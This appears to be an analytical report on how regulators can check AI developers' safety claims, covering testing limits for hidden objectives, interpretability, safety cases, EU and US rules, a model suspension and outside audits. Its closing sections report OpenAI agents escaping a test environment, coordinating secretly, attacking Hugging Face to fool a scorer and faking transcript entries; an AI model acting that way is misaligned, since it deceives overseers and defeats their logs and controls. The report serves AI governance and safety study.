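In the last row, thorough testing makes developers doubt every unsafe system and half of the safe ones, because it turns up results they can't explain. Careless developers don't test, so they remain confident. All 20 of the thorough developers that apply have safe systems, compared with 80% of the careless ones. A regulator that could tell the two groups apart would approve the thorough developers. Otherwise it would have to refuse everyone, because only 86% of all applicants have safe systems and it needs 91%.

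Suppose the regulator and the developer have the same information about a system, but the regulator thinks it is 80% likely to be safe and the developer thinks it is 99% likely. Because neither has private information, this is a disagreement rather than a signalling game, and only new evidence can settle it. Suppose they also agree that a safe system would pass a certain test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time.

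| | Regulator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of safety before the test | 80% | 99% |
| Expected chance of failing the test | 24% | 11% |
| Chance of safety after a pass | 95% | 99.8% |
| Chance of safety after one failure | 33% | 93% |
| Chance of safety after two independent failures | 6% | 61% |

After one failure, the developer would still want to release the system, even if it weighed the possible harm as the regulator does. It hasn't lied, so inspectors would find no false claim to punish, however high their detection rate. Liability also has less effect because the developer doesn't expect to cause the harm, as in the example of Guerreiro and colleagues.

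The regulator can make some use of this optimism. Before the test, the developer puts its chance of failing at only 11%, so it expects to lose little by agreeing that a failure will stop the release. After a failure, it would want to argue, so the regulator should settle the pass mark and the consequences before anyone runs the test. The regulator should also settle what the test measures, because a developer that blames a failure on a badly designed test will not change its mind at all.

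### How far tests can bound the risk

Tests can put an upper limit on the risk only for the kind of use they imitate. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get help with an attack and all of them fail, they can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed less than about 1% of the time. At a 1% success rate, 10,000 attempts by real attackers would still produce about 100 successes, and real attackers may also try methods the testers didn't think of.

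Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. This matters most for claims about what a model is trying to do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, a goal its developers did not intend and cannot see. If it has one, there is an 80% chance that each test would detect it with probability 50%, and a 20% chance that no behavioural test would detect it.

| Tests that find nothing | Chance that the model has a hidden objective |
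|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% |

The first few tests are very useful, but further testing adds almost nothing. The remaining 2.2% comes from assuming that a fifth of hidden objectives never show up in tests, and more tests of the same kind cannot show whether that fraction is right.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that, because of this limit, governments are asking for assurances nobody can give. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each, they compared the model access needed to produce the evidence it accepts with the access independent evaluators usually get. They call the shortfall the audit gap. In each of their seven main cases, evaluators had too little access to verify at least one claim. California's 2025 law had the largest gap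 because of its claims about catastrophic capabilities.

Their argument is narrower than their title suggests. They accept tests of behaviour as adequate evidence that a model has a capability, or that its bias stays within set bounds. They object to using such tests as proof that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. The claim about cyberattacks can involve both kinds of claim. Testers can establish roughly what a model can do if it tries, but if it might hold back during the tests, the developer also needs to show that it didn't, which is a claim about what the model is trying to do.

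Seth and Sankarapu's survey is less solid than this reasoning. They acknowledge that the ratings involve judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. They base their claim that the gap is widening on a qualitative account of trends.

### Looking inside the model

The alternative is evidence about a model's internal workings. Seth and Sankarapu propose that developers who already give evaluators voluntary access should supply three kinds of this evidence.

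- A linear probe is a simple statistical classifier that tries to detect, from a model's internal activity, something such as whether it is being deceptive.
- Activation patching changes parts of that activity to see which ones affect the model's behaviour.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training can show whether the relevant internal pattern emerged during that training.

An independent evaluator would repeat each analysis on secure hardware, compare the results with minimum scores that the developer had no part in setting, and publish the outcome even if the evidence fell short of those scores.

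In one study, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, however, a regulator using such a probe would get about ten false alarms for every deceptive response it caught. In a separate exercise, auditing teams searched for a hidden objective in a model. Teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team denied access to the data, but because of that difference in access, the comparison doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

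Defenders of behavioural tests argue that aviation and medical regulators also work with probabilities, and that better tests combined with safety cases could let AI regulators do the same. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions in which these operate. Their reply seems right for claims about hidden objectives, but it is weaker for narrower claims, for which Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence anyway.

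Sceptics of internal evidence say the methods are too immature. Models often store many features in overlapping patterns of activity, which makes any one feature hard to isolate, and some prominent techniques have done worse than simple probes. Seth and Sankarapu agree that governments should not yet require such evidence. They are more concerned that internal evidence could be just as misleading as the tests it supplements, because a probe might give the same result every time without tracking what matters for safety. They hope requiring three kinds of evidence to agree would reduce this danger. If it doesn't, they think governments should demand less ambitious claims. Secure hardware can currently run some of these analyses on small and medium models, but not all of them on the largest models, which worry regulators most.

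Others would avoid the question by controlling the model. A developer can monitor it and restrict what it can do, so that it causes little harm even if it has a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu say this answers a different question from the one often posed in law. It may still be the better question for a regulator, because restrictions and monitoring are commitments that inspectors can examine, and testers can play the part of a hostile model to see whether the monitoring works. The argument still requires a limit on how capable the real model is compared with the testers.

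Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their view if, for example, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone. They would also revise it if trials showed that internal evidence was no better than good behavioural tests at telling aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones.

### The Nimrod safety case

In other industries, safety cases have failed even when the people writing them could have discovered the danger. In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently worked with the Ministry of Defence to prepare a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified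 the fire risk and prevented the loss.

Haddon-Cave found that the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe after some thirty years of flying. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, endorsed the work without checking it properly.

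The signalling models capture only part of this. BAE Systems knew how much of the work remained undone, and its customer didn't. But nobody was concealing a known fire risk. Everyone was already so confident that they saw little point in looking for one, including the ministry, which might have acted as the sceptical reviewer.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports this conclusion and explain away evidence against it. She thought safety engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

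Confirmation bias can make a good test nearly useless. Suppose analysts sincerely dismiss half of all failures on the earlier test as faults in the test. Safe systems then pass 95% of the time instead of 90%, and unsafe ones 60% instead of 20%. A reported pass raises the regulator's estimate of the probability that the system is safe from 80% to only 86%, which isn't enough for approval. Without the bias, a pass would have raised it to 95%. The regulator could correct for this if it saw every failure and the reason for dismissing it.

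Defenders of safety cases say that Nimrod shows what happens when people do them badly. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision already made, as a misuse of the method, and note that specialists have long criticised safety cases that go unused once written. This defence is reasonable, but it can be used to excuse any failure. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way, partly because the nature of risk makes it hard to produce. Practitioners may also favour a method they have spent their careers using.

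Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them shorter and easier to understand. Some AI researchers have since proposed that regulators review a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. But whatever it is called, a second document written by people trying to prove the system dangerous would directly address Leveson's concern.

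### Rebuilding the safety case for AI

Feakins and colleagues come from safety assurance and think AI researchers have borrowed the field's vocabulary without enough of its method. They mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on tests of a finished system. Aircraft engineers test their engines, for example against bird strikes, but to argue that an aircraft is safe they also point to the design decisions that reduced each hazard. An AI developer would record how it chose its training data and methods with particular dangers in mind, start the safety case before training, and keep updating it until it withdrew the system.

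A risk assessment written before training could help a regulator in a way that Feakins and colleagues don't emphasise, because it cannot have been adjusted to fit the test results. If the developer filed each version with the regulator when it was written, it would struggle to change the record later, and the regulator could see which predictions had failed.

Aircraft engineers can calculate how a thicker engine casing will affect the damage from a broken blade, but AI developers often cannot predict how a change in training data will affect a model's aims or abilities. So even if careful development records showed that the developer had thought about a hazard, the regulator would still need to know whether the countermeasure worked.

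Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection. He thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. The two sides may disagree less than it seems, since both object to an argument built at the end to defend a decision. But a regulator given only the evidence would have to work out for itself why it was sufficient, which the developer is better placed to do.

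At least one team has written a safety case about misalignment for a deployed model. The talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes how the team identified nine ways the model might cause harm and wrote a couple of pages on each, explaining why the evidence showed that the risk was low. The team had previously written detailed cases only for imaginary future models, and found that a real deployment revealed many practical constraints. A regulator could examine each of the nine arguments, but would find it much harder to tell whether the team had missed other ways the model might cause harm.

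### Testing whether anyone understands it

A good safety case used to be evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that this evidence is becoming less reliable, because developers are under pressure to move quickly and AI can produce documents that look coherent without any person understanding them. AI drafting could make a safety case too easy to produce to work as a signal, and could also leave the developer with a poorer understanding of the risk.

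They propose that the person making the decision should have to demonstrate that understanding. The developer would first explain why its account of the system is good enough, including a list of the simplifications in the safety case and why each is close enough to the truth for the decision at hand. The decision-maker would then write a personal statement covering the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and how the company had framed it. For each subject, the decision-maker would have to show an ability to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. The statement would also list what the decision-maker does not understand and whether it matters.

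A regulator could interview an executive and ask, for example, which part of the cyber safety case would fail first if a new hacking tool doubled the model's success rate, and what the company would then do. An executive who had only skimmed a summary would struggle with a series of such questions in person. The interview would therefore restore some of the difference in effort between informed and uninformed developers that AI drafting removes. It would help show which executives understand their safety case, but even a well-informed executive can be wrong about whether a system is safe.

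Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They also tried it on the argument that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone, to see how well it worked under extreme uncertainty. They report that looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the design of the system as well as the argument for its safety. They also devised tests for decision-makers, but nobody took them, so it isn't known whether the tests can distinguish real understanding from good preparation.

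The robotics example also shows that a company building on another developer's AI model needs a safety case for that model before it can complete its own. Barrett and colleagues say that frontier developers do not currently provide one. A regulator reviewing the robots would therefore find a gap in the safety case that the robotics company couldn't fill.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes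 that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The proposal moves the decision to an earlier stage than release. But according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

Several of the measures would give a reviewer something definite to check. According to 卜's summary in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the developer would keep records of its agents' actions that nobody could alter. If staff did not respond to a priority alert within a set time, the training run would pause automatically. An inspector could trigger a test alert and see whether the run paused. The developer would also have a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermined the safety case.

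Other measures address the confirmation bias that Leveson described. A member of a different team would look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team would have to respond to the report. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the run. The leaders responsible for a run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews.

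The dissenter would still work for the company, and might soften the report for the same reasons that staff disguised their findings in the earlier examples. Giving each leader a separate veto helps if they judge independently. If three leaders each had a 50% chance of stopping an unsafe run, it would get through one time in eight, but if they all relied on the same briefing and made the same mistake, it would get through half the time, the same as with one leader. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would like the board and technical staff to have vetoes as well, so that the power does not belong to only one level of management.

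He calls the full set of guidelines a good aspirational list, but doubts that following all of it would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries, among other things, about the reliance on listing risks one by one, which leaves out any risk nobody thought of. He also wants OpenAI to count it as an incident when a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard prevents it. This would give a regulator more incidents to learn from, since attempts should be more common than successes.

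OpenAI says it has since put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Its own staff may carry out these reviews, with oversight from a board committee. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI also agreed in November to give safety case documents to Transluce, an outside evaluator.

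At the end of November, OpenAI went further and called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Under its proposal, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

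Numerical safety limits can also be hard to check. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become considerably more capable without reaching a perplexity threshold. OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have.

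## The powers regulators hold over AI developers

OpenAI's proposals would require developers to demonstrate their safeguards before building anything more powerful. The laws of the EU, California and New York require much less. A developer can sell a frontier model without anyone's approval, and the authorities then need a reason to object. In the disclosure examples, a developer with a bad result could benefit from staying silent under this arrangement, so it matters a lot what the authorities can demand to see afterwards.

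### The European Commission

The EU's AI Act makes the European Commission the regulator of general-purpose AI models, and its AI Office carries out most of the regulation. Developers have had duties under this part of the Act since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents from a developer. If those don't show whether the developer is complying, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts to help. It can also require the developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

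Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, both for misleading it and for refusing it access. A developer with something to hide therefore has some reason to prefer lying, because the Commission will certainly notice a refusal but may not notice a lie.

The AI Office gets much of the information it doesn't have to request through the Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign and use to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the potential of the most capable models to cause large-scale harm. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each such model around the time of its release, and update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. In the report, the developer must explain why the model's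 risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would fail, which makes the report close to a safety case. But the developer can release the model before the AI Office has accepted the report.

The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on serious incidents. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that monitors its models badly has longer after the incident to report it.

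The Act fixes developers' duties in advance but lets the Commission choose whom to investigate. The Commission doesn't have to evaluate any set share of models, so nothing in the Act prevents inspections from dwindling once developers seem honest, as they do in the inspection game. However, if a developer offers safeguards during talks about a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

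### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the law that protects some whistleblowers, has applied since January 2026. It places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state therefore learns something about internal use, which a review tied to release would miss, but it sees only what the developer writes.

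California cannot hold back a release, but its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Its fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

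Neither state can reverse a release, so these fines would not deter a developer whose early release is worth a billion dollars, even if it were certain to be caught. An attorney general could try to count several violations, but would need about a thousand for the fines to match the value of the early release.

The state laws probably do more good as disclosure rules, because customers, investors and regulators with stronger powers can ask about results missing from a published framework. This works if the framework is less vague than most of those that Stelling and colleagues scored.

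Illinois's SB 315 will require audits from 2028. This legal duty creates a commitment to continued checking, which the European and Californian laws lack. How much it deters developers will still depend on whether the auditors can recognise a false claim.

### Voluntary rules in Washington

The federal government has mostly relied on agreements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government a model up to 30 days before its release (S&P Global, 2026). The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The government cannot enforce the accord in court.

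A promise that nobody can enforce is close to cheap talk unless the government has another way to punish a company for breaking it, and export control law provides one. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells the company that it now needs a licence to supply a particular product to foreigners. Wilfully breaking export control law, which includes lying to the department about a controlled export, can bring a fine of $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Few other penalties for misleading an AI regulator would fall so heavily on individuals rather than companies.

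| Regime | Can it stop a release? | What the reviewer sees | When it looks | Most a false statement can cost | Is the rule fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, once the model is on the market | Documents, and the model if needed | Reports from signatories; otherwise when it chooses | 3% of turnover, or €15m if higher | Duties are; the choice to investigate is not |
| California SB 53 | No | Published reports and confidential summaries | At release, about every three months and after incidents | $1m per violation | Duties are |
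| New York RAISE Act | No | Published frameworks and incident reports | Mainly after incidents | $1m, then $3m | Duties are |
| White House accord | No | Nothing it can insist on | No legal schedule | Nothing under the accord | No |
| Export control letter | Yes, within hours | Whatever officials already have | When it chooses | $1m and 20 years in prison | No |

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

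The government sent Anthropic an export control letter ten days after the June order. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic had released only to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

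The letter's exact legal basis is less certain. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) that they believed the department had relied on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, part of a rule about military intelligence uses abroad. They asked what facts supported a finding of that kind, and whether the department had followed the procedure for controlling an emerging technology, which requires consultation between agencies and public notice.

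S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, confirmed at a House hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision that took Anthropic's newest models offline for every customer. He said no such review was required. The decision therefore got less scrutiny within the government than an ordinary export licence, which the State, Defense and Energy departments also review.

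#### What officials knew

The Amazon report that reached officials described prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then tested other models and that several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

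Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but anyone with access to the other models could easily check its claim by giving them the same tasks. That made the claim much closer to hard evidence than a general assurance that Fable 5 was safe would have been.

It isn't clear what the government had checked for itself before it acted. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Kessler declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the committee, adding that the government had evaluated the risk of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether his own bureau had done this analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The government must have known something about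 the model, since Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping it attack Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

A regulator might still have been right to suspend first and test afterwards. In the running example it needed to be 91% sure that a system was safe, and a credible report of a way round the safeguards could easily lower its confidence below that. The suspension lasted 18 days, which is a small loss if the alternative is a serious cyberattack. The case for suspending first is weaker if CAISI could have spent a weekend comparing Fable 5 with other models before the letter went out.

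#### What ended it

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

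Lutnick's letter lifting the licence requirement lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. The detailed terms of these commitments are not public. The letter reserves the right to restore the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for restoring it and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

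#### What the suspension shows about deterrence

The episode is good evidence that the American government can halt a release within hours, and officials clearly want other companies to remember it. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." The June order is voluntary, but a company deciding whether to follow it has to consider what happened to Anthropic.

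It is harder to tell whether companies have become more cautious as a result. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, but only after the government asked it to. OpenAI might have agreed even without the example of Fable 5.

We can learn even less about honesty from the suspension. Nobody publicly accused Anthropic of a false statement, and it had let the government test its safeguards before release. Suspensions deter carelessness less when careful developers can also be suspended, just as fines deter less when some are imposed by mistake. Suppose a suspension costs a developer $200 million, and the chance of one is 30% for a careless developer and 25% for a careful one. Being careful then saves only $10 million on average, although both developers have reason to fear a suspension. Published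 criteria would help because developers could see which precautions reduce the risk.

The threat could also discourage developers from looking for flaws. Anthropic has promised to tell the government when it finds significant ways around its safeguards, but it now has reason to worry that such a report could lead to another suspension. Anthropic and several other companies have begun drafting a common scale for the severity of these flaws. It scores how much a method helps an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use, and how hard it is to discover. If the government adopted such a scale and said which scores would lead to a suspension, developers could report minor flaws with less fear. Because the companies would be helping to write the rule that governs them, the government would need to set the threshold itself.

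### Who does the looking

Each of these regimes needs people who can tell whether a developer's claims are true. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors do this work with deep access to unpublished company information, including the insides of models, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model that customers never use can still cause harm. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions no longer held.

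The proposal distinguishes four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much an audit relies on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
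| AAL-3 | Take fewer of the company's statements for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

The levels are in effect a scale of detection rates. An AAL-1 audit might catch honest mistakes and careless testing, but a company determined to mislead its auditors could still control much of what they saw. A regulator that relied on such audits would be trying to deter deliberate lies with a method that cannot reliably detect them. Some of the proposal's many signatories work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might be expected to favour more auditing, but they openly acknowledge that the upper levels don't exist yet.

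#### Private verifiers

Several American bills would license private companies to check AI developers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that this approach appeals because legislators understand frontier AI less well than developers do, and their rules go out of date quickly. Private verifiers would be closer to the technology and would compete to develop better standards, while the state set the goals. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

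California's SB 813, as LawAI describes it, goes further by shielding developers from lawsuits over harm if they meet the standards of a private body accredited by the attorney general. LawAI wrote that the bill had failed in the 2026 session, but according to later reports, the governor signed it. As introduced in 2025, another California bill, AB 1405, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would let the public report auditors' misconduct.

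LawAI objects that under most of these plans the developer chooses and pays its verifier. A strict verifier would lose business to a lenient one, as strict auditors did in Gujarat before the experiment there. Even honest verifiers' certificates would be less reliable if developers could try several verifiers and show only the best result. If each of five verifiers would mistakenly certify an unsafe system 20% of the time, independently of the others, a developer that took such a system to all five would get at least one certificate 67% of the time. Requiring verifiers to report every refusal to the state would stop developers from hiding refusals, but it wouldn't remove the pressure to be lenient.

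Brundage and colleagues recognise the conflict of interest. They recommend disclosing financial ties, setting standard terms so that companies cannot shop around, and requiring a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers. They also want an official body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. However, they only call for urgent work on alternative ways to pay for audits.

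LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would lose money if it underestimated the risk, so it would have a reason to assess the risk carefully. But every policy has a limit, and an insurer, like a developer facing bankruptcy, has no reason to care about losses beyond what it can be made to pay. Insurers also price risks from past claims, and there have been few AI catastrophes.

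#### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. OpenAI later agreed to share safety case documents with Transluce, which is a step towards embedded evaluation.

An embedded evaluator could see things that a visiting inspector would miss, such as how hard staff tried to bring out a dangerous ability. In the model of visible and hidden effort, the developer gains from letting the reviewer see more. That gives a conscientious company a reason to keep the pledge, but a company that started neglecting safety would have a reason to narrow it. Because the pledges are voluntary, the evaluators' influence will depend on whom they may tell about a problem, whether the company can edit what they publish,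 and who can remove them.

### What outsiders found at OpenAI

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face gives an early indication of how such terms work. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when they got out of their test environment. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI didn't discover that its agents were responsible until 20 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes earlier clues, and OpenAI has conceded that some of them could have led it to respond sooner.

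OpenAI then invited in three outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the critic of safety cases. They describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their investigation was much smaller than a full one. METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

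| | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | Time for a full investigation |
| Records | Over 70,000 messages and files between agents, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| People | In-depth conversations with nine researchers | A remit to judge OpenAI's own investigation |
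| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which drove about 5% of the agents | The internal model that drove about 95% |
| Questions | What the agents did and why, up to 13 July | How the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's fixes would work |
| Publication | Their own conclusions | The final say over non-public details |

They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had been communicating through a message board they had improvised in a software storage system. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers to the test, as many people had assumed. The transcripts show that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating.

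An outsider with only a press release could not have corrected this. The investigators also learned more because they kept asking. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. They noted the gaps in their draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. A company that wanted to limit the damage could have stopped at the first set without falsifying any document.

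#### Records that the agents could alter

To hide their cheating, some agents worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts contained such faked entries. The fakes they found were small experiments and easy to spot. The researchers saw no sign that any agent had successfully edited a log afterwards, but they couldn't rule it out.

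If an AI system can write to the logs that describe it, a developer could hand over every log in good faith and still pass on false ones. Such logs are not hard evidence, so record-keeping rules need to cover where records are stored as well as who has to keep them.

The investigators had too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch their own agents lying, but aren't confident that they would have.

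#### How independent the investigation was

METR took no payment, although the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove any non-public information. It also limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while a private version had over 100. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

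*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* also discloses that its writers knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their judgements during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor that companies must admit by law would have less reason to worry about being invited back. One reader, commenting on the online version, blamed OpenAI for the investigation's terms and suggested that the law should require investigations of incidents above a set severity, with access like that of the agency that investigates American air crashes.

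#### What the investigation shows about deterrence

The episode shows that knowledgeable outsiders can reconstruct a complicated incident quickly when the company cooperates, which is some evidence that a well-staffed regulator could achieve a useful detection rate. But OpenAI volunteered for this scrutiny, so the episode cannot show that a threat of inspection makes companies honest. It may also make outside access look more effective than it is, because a company with more to hide might not have invited anyone.

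Existing laws would have been hard to apply to this incident. The agents mostly ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so powers tied to release mostly did not apply. The European Commission could not yet enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents were being tested on hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion for tests applies.

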